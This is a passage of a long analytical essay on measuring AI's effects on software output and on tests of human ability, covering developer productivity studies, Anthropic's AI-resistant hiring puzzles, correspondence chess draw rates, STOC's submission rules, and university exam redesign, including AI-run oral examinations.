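Researchers can also use records of past work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it.) Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

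To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. To account for other changes at the company, they also tracked developers who weren't using AI in the same month, including 113 who never adopted either of the company's two main AI coding tools. They estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase in output.

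The rest of the increase reached everybody at about the same time. If a better model and a new deadline arrive in the same month and everyone's output rises, the records don't show how much each contributed. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by somewhere between about 1.5, if it caused none of the shared increase, and 2.09, if it caused all of it. Even 1.5 isn't a firm minimum, because most of that gain grew as people used AI more, and developers with more work to do may use AI more.

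The comparison weakened as AI spread through the company. After the last of three major model releases, only 36 developers were working without AI, too few to show reliably whether the new model had helped its users. Even those 36 had some exposure to AI, because automated reviewers checked most pull requests, whoever wrote them.

The records gave better evidence of how the work had changed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but faults can go unnoticed for a long time, especially when fewer people are reading the code. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers weren't reaching the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces,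 though none of these measures shows how useful the extra code was.

### Borrowing a comparison group from the past

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They suspected that many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately, so they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, rather than from the present.

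The estimated effect of AI depended heavily on the measure of output. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for users). Demirer and colleagues think the people who review and assemble the code are holding back the gains. The crowded review queues at He and colleagues' company fit this explanation.

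The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

Comparing AI users with developers from the past has its own weakness, because anything else that changed during the year can look like an effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. The method will also become less useful over time. Someone who adopted an agent in early 2026 is matched with someone from early 2025, when many programmers already used chatbots and autocomplete, so the result partly compares newer AI with older AI.

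### What METR has done since

METR said it was redesigning the developer study, but in early December 2026 its home page still featured the first experiment and no new one. METR's published work on the question has mostly relied on other kinds of evidence.

An exploratory analysis by METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. The estimates implied that AI made staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. METR treats this as a rough upper limit, partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time without AI. The person with the largest time saving also ran the most agents at once, so experiments where people do one task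 at a time may understate how much AI can help.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which is hard to reconcile with Demirer and colleagues' finding that 17 times as much code led to 1.3 times as many releases. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

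In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Outsiders can't check this assessment the way TFD could reanalyse the second developer experiment, for which METR had released the data.

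## Case reports from hiring, contests and scholarly review

METR could stop and redesign its experiment when people no longer wanted to work without AI, but employers, contest organisers and conference committees have to keep judging people. Some have published accounts of how AI affected their tests and what they changed. These accounts describe tests in real use, where candidates had a job or a title to gain, but none comes from a controlled trial.

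### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published by Tristan Hume in January 2026, describes the take-home test he designed to hire performance engineers for Anthropic. These engineers make programs run faster on particular chips. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

Candidates receive a simulator of an imaginary chip, similar to those that run AI models, and a slow program for it that searches a tree of data one step at a time. They must make the program run in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The chip can apply one instruction to many numbers at once and run several instructions per cycle, and the first version could also split work between several processors. Hume wanted more possible improvements than anyone could make in the four hours allowed,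 so that even strong candidates would get different scores. He let candidates use AI, as they would on the job, and expected that a long problem would still leave them work to do themselves.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result, although the test could still identify the few who did better. Hume started a second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. He also added features to the chip, removed the part about multiple processors, and cut the time to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

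The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that the chip's memory speed ruled out further gains, a mistake most people also make. When Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it matched the best two-hour score by a human candidate, and that candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4. Further runs in Anthropic's harness confirmed that Opus 4.5 could beat people within the time limit.

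Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted a test where people could show that they still mattered in AI-assisted work. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. This would have used the AI-alone score as the baseline, as Peh and colleagues recommend. Hume objected that people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the task. Claude would be well ahead by then, and a candidate's best strategy might be to watch it work.

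For his first replacement, Hume adapted a difficult problem he had solved at work: rearranging a grid of data without causing delays in the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 found a workaround he hadn't considered. He blocked it, and the model seemed stuck, but it solved the problem when he gave it more time to think. Hume believes it had learned from the many engineers who had faced similar problems.

Hume then tried a much less familiar test, made up of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games. Candidates write programs with as few instructions as possible, using a tiny and awkward set of commands. He provides no debugging tools, because deciding whether to build one, perhaps with AI, is part of the test. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform it. He doesn't report how many times the model tried each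 puzzle, and a few failures can't establish a low AI floor.

The puzzles are less realistic, and Hume calls realism "a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code, all of which are hard to assess objectively in two hours. Hume argues that the puzzles simulate novel work instead. They may also favour people who play this kind of game, which would be a new source of Messick's construct-irrelevant easiness.

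### The lead of people with unlimited time

Anthropic released the original task for anyone to try without a time limit, with these results for comparison:

| Attempt | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human two-hour result) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
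| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

More time and a better harness cut Opus 4.5's result by 24 per cent (lower is better), so a designer who tried only a casual session would have greatly underestimated the model. Hume says the fastest human solution was still substantially better than any of Claude's, but he gives no figure for it.

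That lead was over the models of January 2026. Anthropic has since released much stronger ones, so the lead may no longer exist. Publishing the task also exposes it to contamination, like any public benchmark.

### Rules for other applicants

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company says otherwise. They may use Claude to prepare for interviews and to polish an application they have drafted themselves. Anthropic therefore tests how well performance engineering applicants work with AI and, by default, how well other applicants work without it.

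The default rule is easier to enforce in a live interview than in a take-home test, where an applicant who ignores it may gain an advantage over an honest one. Anthropic still uses a live interview question that Hume wrote in 2023, even though Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. He says the company kept it because its other live questions aren't AI-resistant either. A question that AI can answer may still be useful if the interviewer can see that the candidate isn't using AI.

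Bronte, an investment firm, had relied on short live interviews for a different reason. Hempton (2026), who co-founded the firm, writes in *AI and hiring* that it was looking for intelligence and curiosity, which are hard to see in a CV. It interviewed everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and had personalised their application in any way, and most interviews lasted five minutes. Hempton believes that AI is making it harder for employers to find good staff and sees no obvious remedy. AI probably makes a policy like Bronte's harder to run, because an assistant can personalise hundreds of applications in the time a person once needed for one. Personalisation then shows little about an applicant's interest, and the firm has many more people to interview. The interviews could remain informative, but five minutes is a very small sample of someone's ability and probably favours people who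 make a good first impression.

### Correspondence chess, where everyone has an engine

Correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks to choose a move, allows them to consult a computer during a game, unlike ordinary chess tournaments. Everyone can use engines, programs that analyse positions and suggest moves, and the best engines are far stronger than any human. Correspondence chess therefore faced the problem of every participant having a strong assistant before most examinations did.

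Top correspondence chess events used to produce clear winners. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards himself won the 32nd championship, which ended in October 2022, with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 120 games in that final produced only one decisive result, excluding forfeits and the clerical error, which is a draw rate of more than 99 per cent.

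The gap between the best and worst players had been shrinking for some time. In ICCF's official results for the *World Championship 24 Final*, which started in 2009, the last-placed player lost eight of 16 games, three of them by default. In the *World Championship 29 Final*, which started in 2015, the last-placed player lost only three. A commenter on US Chess' *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* wrote that in the 32nd final nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. If so, all the others scored between 7 and 9 points out of 16.

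Engines may not be the only cause, because draws have also become more common in games where players can't consult them. According to The Spectator, 75 per cent of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, were decisive, compared with fewer than 25 per cent in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. Players make fewer mistakes now. Even so, the final that Edwards won had far more draws than Carlsen's matches.

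With so many draws, it can take thousands of games to identify the better player. A player who tends to win 70 per cent of decisive games would win 14 out of 20 on average, while a player with no advantage would win at least 14 about 6 per cent of the time. So 20 decisive games provide reasonable evidence of who is better. A player needs about 40 games to get 20 decisive ones if half of all games are decisive, but about 2,400, or 150 championship finals, if only one in 120 is. Giving players more time to think doesn't solve this, as finalists already have 50 days for every ten moves.

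*ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) is a discussion on TalkChess, a computer chess forum. In November 2023, one member counted 55 draws so far in the 33rd final and joked that 17 copies of Stockfish, a leading engine, were playing. Another later found a qualifying group in which every game was drawn and the organisers seemed to have listed all the players as winners. A third argued that ratings no longer meant much, because the players who were on top when engines took over would stay there. He thought that, apart from clerical errors and deaths, players now lost only by trying unusual openings, giving the engine too little time or losing interest. If he is right, the results now depend partly on the players' patience.

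In a magazine article about his title, Edwards (2023) argues that human effort still matters alongside the engines. He calls it a fantasy that anyone with Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the top players, and challenges doubters to prove otherwise. He attributes the draws partly to the "mammoth investment in human time" that every correspondence grandmaster makes. One of his games from the final shows what a person might add. He spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn, as part of a plan that he thought extended too far ahead for the engines to calculate. But he worked out that the next stage would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and chess rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another route, and the game was drawn.

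The results can't rank the finalists if they all put in the same effort, though Edwards may be right that a draw takes skill and effort. A contest between finalists and amateurs with the same engine would test his claim better. Chess also differs from an examination, where everyone with a strong assistant may pass, because a better engine also helps the opponent find the moves that save a draw.

### A conference that asks for videos

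Researchers in theoretical computer science compete for places at leading conferences such as the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), and hiring committees often treat an accepted paper as a sign of ability. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 2027 programme committee warns that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or the field. The committee's 99 members worried about having too many papers to discuss properly, and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

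They voted for several new rules. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors, committee members and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper.

The committee had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list from STOC contains 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit, so this doesn't show that the limit failed. But a limit on papers per person doesn't stop the total from growing when more people submit. Newcomers who each generate a single paper can all still submit, and the committee expected them to be the least familiar with its standards.

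The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses the rules in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He thinks the limit could hurt students whose advisers are on many papers, since an adviser may have to leave some students' work out. Making submissions public could also lead authors to hold back early results that competitors might build on, or to use AI to extend those results quickly. He welcomes the return of authors' names, which STOC had removed in 2023, because someone has to take responsibility for the paper. But reviewers may be more forgiving of a famous author.

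The video does make it harder to submit a paper that no author has read. Fortnow notes that AI could generate a convincing video of an author but considers this too expensive for now. He worries more about authors who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and organisation as long as a visible author gives the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That rule is hard to reconcile with STOC's *Call for Papers*, which describes the written submission as the primary object of review. Watching all the videos would take about 555 to 830 hours, so reviewers will probably watch mainly when they are already suspicious. Authors who are unfairly suspected would then face an extra test.

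A recorded talk also leaves out live questions, the part of a presentation that worried the committee most. An author can study an AI-written explanation, rehearse it and record it several times. A short live conversation would reveal more, but arranging 1,665 of them would be a huge task.

The disclosure rule relies on honesty. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which has replaced its ban on AI-generated text with a duty to disclose substantive uses. But *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026), in *Inside Higher Ed*, reports that fear of bias against AI discourages many academics from disclosing that they use it. If reviewers think less of papers with AI in them, the rule will put the most honest authors at a disadvantage.

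### Choosing whom to hire

Universities also judge people by their papers, and that evidence is quickly losing value. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) argues that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician could use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in a few weeks. If so, a list of theorems has the same weakness as Ben's answer to the dilution question.

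Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that academics counted papers too much even before AI. He recommends considering guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who propose that a hiring committee look at no more than three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to examine candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example in a "chalk talk" given at a blackboard.

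Limiting the number of papers removes the reward for quantity, but candidates can still generate thirty papers with AI and submit the best three. The special treatment of older work also favours people who were publishing before July 2026 and will do little to help judge those who start later. Reading fewer papers should at least leave more time for each. When Fortnow ran a department, he asked applicants for a single paper, but he isn't sure that someone read it every time.

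A candidate can pass a test of understanding without being able to discover a proof, and an assistant can teach a candidate to explain a result it found. This is a serious objection if the department wants to know who made the discovery, but less so if it wants people who can explain and develop mathematics, as several recent proposals recommend. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, advises the profession to give less credit for proving a result first when AI can do so with little work. It suggests giving credit for good explanations and new questions, and perhaps accepting explanatory videos with job applications. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. All of these methods take more staff time than counting papers, and some may favor confident speakers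 over better mathematicians.

Changing the criteria also affects what young researchers choose to work on. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, asks departments to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they will reward. That would be fairer than changing the criteria after people have applied, but departments would have to commit to criteria before knowing which ones work.

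Committees can't easily fall back on other documents. Fortnow expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once hiring depends on them. Recommendation letters were already as positive as their writers could honestly make them, and many now seem to come from AI. One reader of his post would ignore any obviously AI-written letter and assume that the recommender thought little of the candidate, which could punish a candidate because a busy professor used AI. Fortnow also suggests that an AI could read applications more thoroughly than professors do and interview candidates about their research, though he suspects that departments would be uneasy about this.

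### Checking whether a new test predicts anything

Hume could show that his old test had failed by running Claude on it, but showing that the new one works is harder because that depends on how the people it selects perform later. For the original test, he describes a candidate who scored far above everyone else and soon solved a problem that was blocking a launch, and he says several of the best engineers came straight from university. For the new puzzles, he reports that scores "correlate well" with the quality of candidates' past work and that a very capable colleague outscored every candidate so far. These signs are encouraging, but he gives no correlation or sample size, and past work isn't the same as later job performance.

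Tracking how the people Anthropic hired perform wouldn't fully solve this, because the company doesn't see how rejected candidates would have done. Suppose test scores and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among 1,000 applicants, and the company hires the 50 with the highest scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among those 50 will be only about 0.21, because their scores are similar. A sample of 50 is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.21 from zero, so a useful test could look worthless. The company could get better evidence by giving the puzzles to existing engineers with a wide range of performance, although those engineers also passed an earlier selection.

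STOC's committee describes its new rules as experiments and plans to keep those that work. But it introduced them together, in a year when AI was improving quickly, so if the quality of papers or talks changes, the committee won't be able to tell which rule caused it. A more informative trial would randomly assign some reviewers to watch the videos and others to judge the paper alone, then compare the two groups' predictions with how well authors answer questions at the conference in June. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is asking its community about possible changes to its reviewing. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open until 4 January 2027, five months before the STOC talks.

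## Examinations in schools, universities and the professions

Students at one large Australian university made more than 2.2 million submissions in 2024, according to the University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, compared with the 1,665 that STOC's committee had to judge. Staff can't question every student about every piece of work, so they have to decide where they need proof that a student can do the work, and how to get it.

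### Marks from unsupervised work

In the best-known test of whether markers notice AI-written answers, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted ChatGPT's unedited answers to University of Reading psychology exams on behalf of 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Markers missed 94 per cent of the AI answers (Scimex, *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*). The AI answers scored about half a grade higher than those of real students (Times Higher Education, *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus*, 2024). If a student had rewritten part of an AI answer, markers would probably have found it even harder to detect.

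*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) compared 165 AI-generated responses with the results of 128 first-year students. The AI responses earned a first, the top class of British degree, and their marks varied much less than the students'. The study notes that this smaller variation partly comes from averaging many answers. Still, if every student submitted answers like these, the exam would barely distinguish strong students from weak ones.

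*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a compulsory course that in 2025 replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The content, marking and examiner stayed the same, but the failure rate rose to 18.4 per cent, from between 2.1 and 5.7 per cent in each of the previous four years. In total, 1,066 students took the course over the five years. AI is probably not responsible for the whole increase, because working at home can help students in other ways and the failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The paper describes the result as an association.

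A much larger study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found less damage. It analysed 72,730 course offerings between 2016 and 2025. If students were replacing their own effort with AI, grades should have risen most in courses that relied on take-home essays and problem sets. The effects were small, and their size depended on the adjustment for COVID-19. The link between students' pre-college test scores and their grades hadn't detectably weakened in those courses either. This may be partly because instructors had been moving away from take-home work since before ChatGPT. A course grade also combines several pieces of work, so it can remain informative even when one of them is no longer good evidence.

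### Detecting AI-written text

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) cites a study in which untrained readers did no better than chance at identifying text written by GPT-3, a model much older than today's. Brief training raised their accuracy to about 55 per cent. The paper adds that detection software fails so often that responsible institutions have largely stopped using it. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), guidance commissioned by Australia's higher-education regulator, calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible".

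Even a fairly good detector would miss some AI-written essays and wrongly flag some honest students. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would wrongly flag ten students, who may have no way to prove their innocence. Of the 590 essays it didn't flag, AI would have written 100, or about one in six. If AI had written 900 of the 1,000, nearly two-thirds of the unflagged essays would be AI-written. AI use is common enough to make this a practical concern. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of UK undergraduates said they used AI to help with assessed work, though presumably much of that help fell short of writing the whole piece.

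With a perfect AI detector, a teacher would know which essays to disregard but still wouldn't know what the students who submitted them could do.

### Rules that nobody can enforce

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* (2024) that universities should worry less about whether students break rules and more about whether marks are valid. In their view, cheating matters mainly because it leads a university to certify abilities that a student hasn't shown. An exam that prevents a disabled student from showing what they can do also produces an invalid mark, so universities should weigh the two problems together. If a marker can't tell what a student contributed, the marker can give no credit as a matter of assessment, without judging the student's character.

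They conclude that institutions shouldn't set rules that students are likely to break. Suppose two students would each score 60 alone and 85 with AI. The teacher bans AI, and only one of them obeys. That student gets 60 and the other gets 85, so a teacher who trusts the ban will think the second student is much better. Without the ban, both would get 85, and the teacher would at least know that they had used AI.

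In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu apply this to "traffic light" schemes, which tell students how much AI they may use on each assignment. The schemes communicate rules but leave the assignment unchanged. Carrigan (2026) replies that stating expectations still has value because it gets people talking about AI, lets norms develop and allows more precise misconduct procedures. He may be right about students' habits, but a university deciding whether someone can graduate needs some assurance that they followed the rules. Dawson and colleagues note that even honour codes, for which the evidence is strong, reduce cheating only very slightly.

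Their argument is less convincing on fairness. They point out that one student's unearned grade shouldn't lower anyone else's when a university marks against a fixed standard, but an honest student can still lose out because employers and scholarship committees compare grades.

### Secured and open assessment at Sydney

The University of Sydney (2024) announced an assessment system designed around what it can enforce. From the second semester of 2025, it would divide assessments into secure and open ones. Staff supervise secure assessments in person and decide whether students may use AI in them. Open assessments are unsupervised, and staff can't ban or restrict AI in them. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities, reported that about 25,000 assessments would be reclassified.

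A secure assessment can include AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of architecture, where practitioners already use image generators. A student could demonstrate their skill with these tools in a supervised meeting with a mock client. The supervisor controls which tools are available, so it is clear what the mark measures.

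Security is expensive and intrusive, because invigilators have to control phones, earpieces, rings and smart glasses. In 2024, the University of Sydney already ran about 1,900 exams with 220,000 individual sittings, and 460 mid-semester tests with another 67,000 sittings. It therefore wants to place secure assessments at milestones in a degree instead of requiring one in every course. Science students, for instance, might practise experimental skills in several courses with open assessments, then take an oral exam and a supervised skills test as part of a final project.

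It is harder to decide how much each kind of mark should count. Sydney's guidance suggests giving open work more weight because students put more effort into it. Suppose open work counts for 60 per cent and secure work for 40. A student with 90 on open work and 50 on secure work gets 74, and so does a student with 70 and 80. The second student has shown much more under supervision, but an employer who sees only the 74 can't tell. Some disciplines have considered requiring students to pass the secure assessments, and grading only those. The required pass would guarantee a minimum standard. If only secure work were graded, employers could also use the final grade to compare students above that minimum.

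Lodge and colleagues describe three ways to organise such checks. Sydney's plan is closest to the first, which collects secure evidence across a whole degree. This needs fewer secure assessments, but staff have to coordinate their courses, and it suits professional degrees better than flexible ones. The second requires students to pass at least one secure assessment in every course. It is quicker to introduce but relies on dozens of course coordinators to each run a secure test. The third combines the two. The guidance isn't binding, though Australian universities have a legal duty to ensure that graduates have met their degree's learning outcomes.

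These sources agree, but they are less independent than they look. Dawson co-wrote *Validity matters more than cheating*, *Talk is cheap* and the regulator's guidance. Danny Liu, who works at Sydney, co-wrote the last two.

### Supervised tests, in person and online

A supervised test without AI supports a clear but narrow claim about what someone can do alone in a limited time. It does not measure the ability to carry out projects that take weeks or skill in using AI. Lodge and colleagues warn that universities may return to timed exams because the format is familiar, which could reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities.

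The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) limits schools to one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the final school qualification in New South Wales, and caps that task at 15 per cent of the school-based component. These limits restrict how much a student can gain by copying, but they don't make the remaining task more secure.

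Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn partly through the tools that universities now treat as a threat. For a student who uses an assistant to cope with dense text, a ban could have the same effect as writing a history exam in difficult prose. An examiner could provide a tool that only simplifies the wording, but would have to check that it doesn't also supply the answers. Timetabling can also be unfair. IT之家's *为防AI作弊，澳大利亚高校重新拥抱口试和线下考试* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Guardian, describes complaints at the University of Queensland about oral tests at night and on weekends. A teacher at another Australian university feared that a rush to make assessment secure would harm disabled students and those who care for relatives.

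Supervision is also becoming harder. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an assessment expert warns that a case in New Zealand is "the tip of the iceberg" and that banning AI glasses won't solve the problem.

Remote supervision, usually through a webcam and software, is weaker still. In 2024, Dawson and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that it effectively detects cheating, and cited early evidence that it doesn't. Students score lower in remotely supervised exams than in unsupervised online ones, which researchers have taken as a sign that supervision deters cheating, but being watched at home could also lower scores by making honest students anxious. Sydney accepts only in-person supervision as secure, and cites professional accreditation requirements among its reasons. Lodge and colleagues say degrees that depend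 on online assessment need close scrutiny, partly because of deepfakes, but they don't tell universities to abandon online assessment.

### Oral examinations and paired tasks

An oral examination can be the second half of a paired task, in which students first produce something with any help they like and then answer questions about it under supervision. The University of Sydney suggests pairing an open presentation with a secure question-and-answer session. As with a job applicant's chalk talk, the result is evidence that students understand the work, but not that they could do it alone.

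Oral exams with human examiners take a lot of staff time. Sarne and colleagues cite a programming course where 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 staff hours, of which the conversations took about 105. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) notes that examiners' hours grow with enrolment and that consistent marking depends on a script. It also cites courses in which students' stress fell after their first oral exam.

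Sarne and colleagues replaced the examiner with an AI for all 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. They then had 16 minutes, in a recorded room with no invigilator, to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. A good answer usually made the next question harder, and a poor one made it easier. One AI agent scored the code and another scored the conversation, which counted for three-quarters of the grade.

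On the final exercise, the correlation between the code and conversation scores was −0.07, so students who submitted better code didn't tend to explain it better. The conversation score had a correlation of 0.42 with students' grade averages. That is encouraging, but it could partly reflect fluent writing, and the researchers didn't compare the AI's marks with those of human examiners. All 546 sittings cost at most about $750 in model fees.

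One student couldn't explain a command that ended a loop in their code, and said they hadn't written that line. The student still scored 69 on the conversation. With a code score of 90, their final grade would be about 74. A course that wants proof of understanding may therefore need to require students to pass the questions, instead of averaging that score with the score for the work the questions are meant to check.

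Ipeirotis and Rizakos used an AI examiner to give the oral final exam in a New York University course on managing AI products. It asked about each student's project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models graded each transcript separately, read one another's assessments and revised their own. The researchers fixed several faults after the first group of students took the exam and before the second group did.

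| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Examiner's questions that were really several at once | 31% | 11% |
| Scores on which all three graders agreed, before conferring | 29% | 49% |
| Scores on which all three graders agreed, after conferring | 74% | 86% |
| Survey respondents who found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
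| Respondents who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Respondents who thought it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |

The graders' agreement after conferring is weak evidence of accuracy, because by then each had read the others' reasons. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams. The instructor marked more generously than the AI but accepted most of its stricter scores after seeing its evidence. A fairer check would use experts who hadn't seen the AI's marks.

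When told to choose one of eight cases at random, the AI picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, which a human examiner would have been unlikely to do. Early candidates could have tipped off later ones, so the researchers now use ordinary code to make the choice. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam on top of a $99 monthly voice subscription, and the researchers estimate that a 30-minute exam beyond the subscription's limits would cost about $3.40. Some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than their usual exams. But one student said they knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure, which is a problem if the exam is meant to test product management.

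### Marking the process, and allowing AI openly

Teachers can also ask for drafts, notes or chat logs and mark how a student worked. Lodge and colleagues say assessment should emphasise the process of learning, among other things, and these records can help a teacher give feedback. They are weaker as proof that the student did the work, because a student can ask an assistant for three rough drafts as easily as for one finished essay. Logs that a testing platform records automatically are harder to fake, but they don't capture what a student does on a second device. Collecting records of students' work also takes away some of their privacy, and marking the records takes time. Students who do most of their planning in their heads may lose marks because they have few notes or drafts to submit.

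Openly allowing AI removes the need for a rule that nobody can check. But the mark is an aided score, so it doesn't show what the student added. Sydney mainly treats open work as a way to learn, although the Turkish school trial suggested that students can skip the learning. The university gives every student free access to Microsoft's Copilot, but those who can pay for a stronger assistant may still have an advantage.

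### English tests for students who will use AI

Universities use tests such as TOEFL and IELTS to decide whether applicants know enough English to study in the language. Gui (2026) argues in *When the Target Domain Changes* that unaided scores now support this decision less well. The decision rests on a chain of inferences, of the kind Kane describes, from test performance to English proficiency and then to the ability to cope with university work. If students now read, translate and revise with AI, the last inference is weaker. One applicant might write slowly alone but use an assistant well, while another with a higher score might accept the assistant's mistakes. A timed essay would rank them by their unaided writing, which makes up less of students' work than it used to.

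Gui calls this "AI-mediated construct drift". As with Ben's marks, the usual consistency statistics may not reveal the problem. Gui's argument is theoretical and includes no data showing that predictions have got worse. Studies that Gui cites found that English scores were already an imperfect guide to academic results. In ChatBench, unaided ability mattered about half as much when people worked with AI, which fits the argument, but its multiple-choice questions are very different from a degree.

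Gui would give every candidate the same assistant, with the same model version, instructions and time limits, and log how they use it. In one proposed task, candidates write an argument based on two academic texts. The assistant may explain words, summarise single paragraphs and point out where a draft is hard to follow, but it may not write the argument. Candidates also receive an AI-written summary with two planted errors and must find and correct them. Examiners could score the essay and the error-checking separately.

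Standardising the assistant removes the advantage of paying for a better one. But the limits may be artificial, as Gui acknowledges, because students will have assistants that write whole paragraphs. Gui presents the design as a way to study AI-assisted communication and doesn't recommend that admissions tests adopt it yet.

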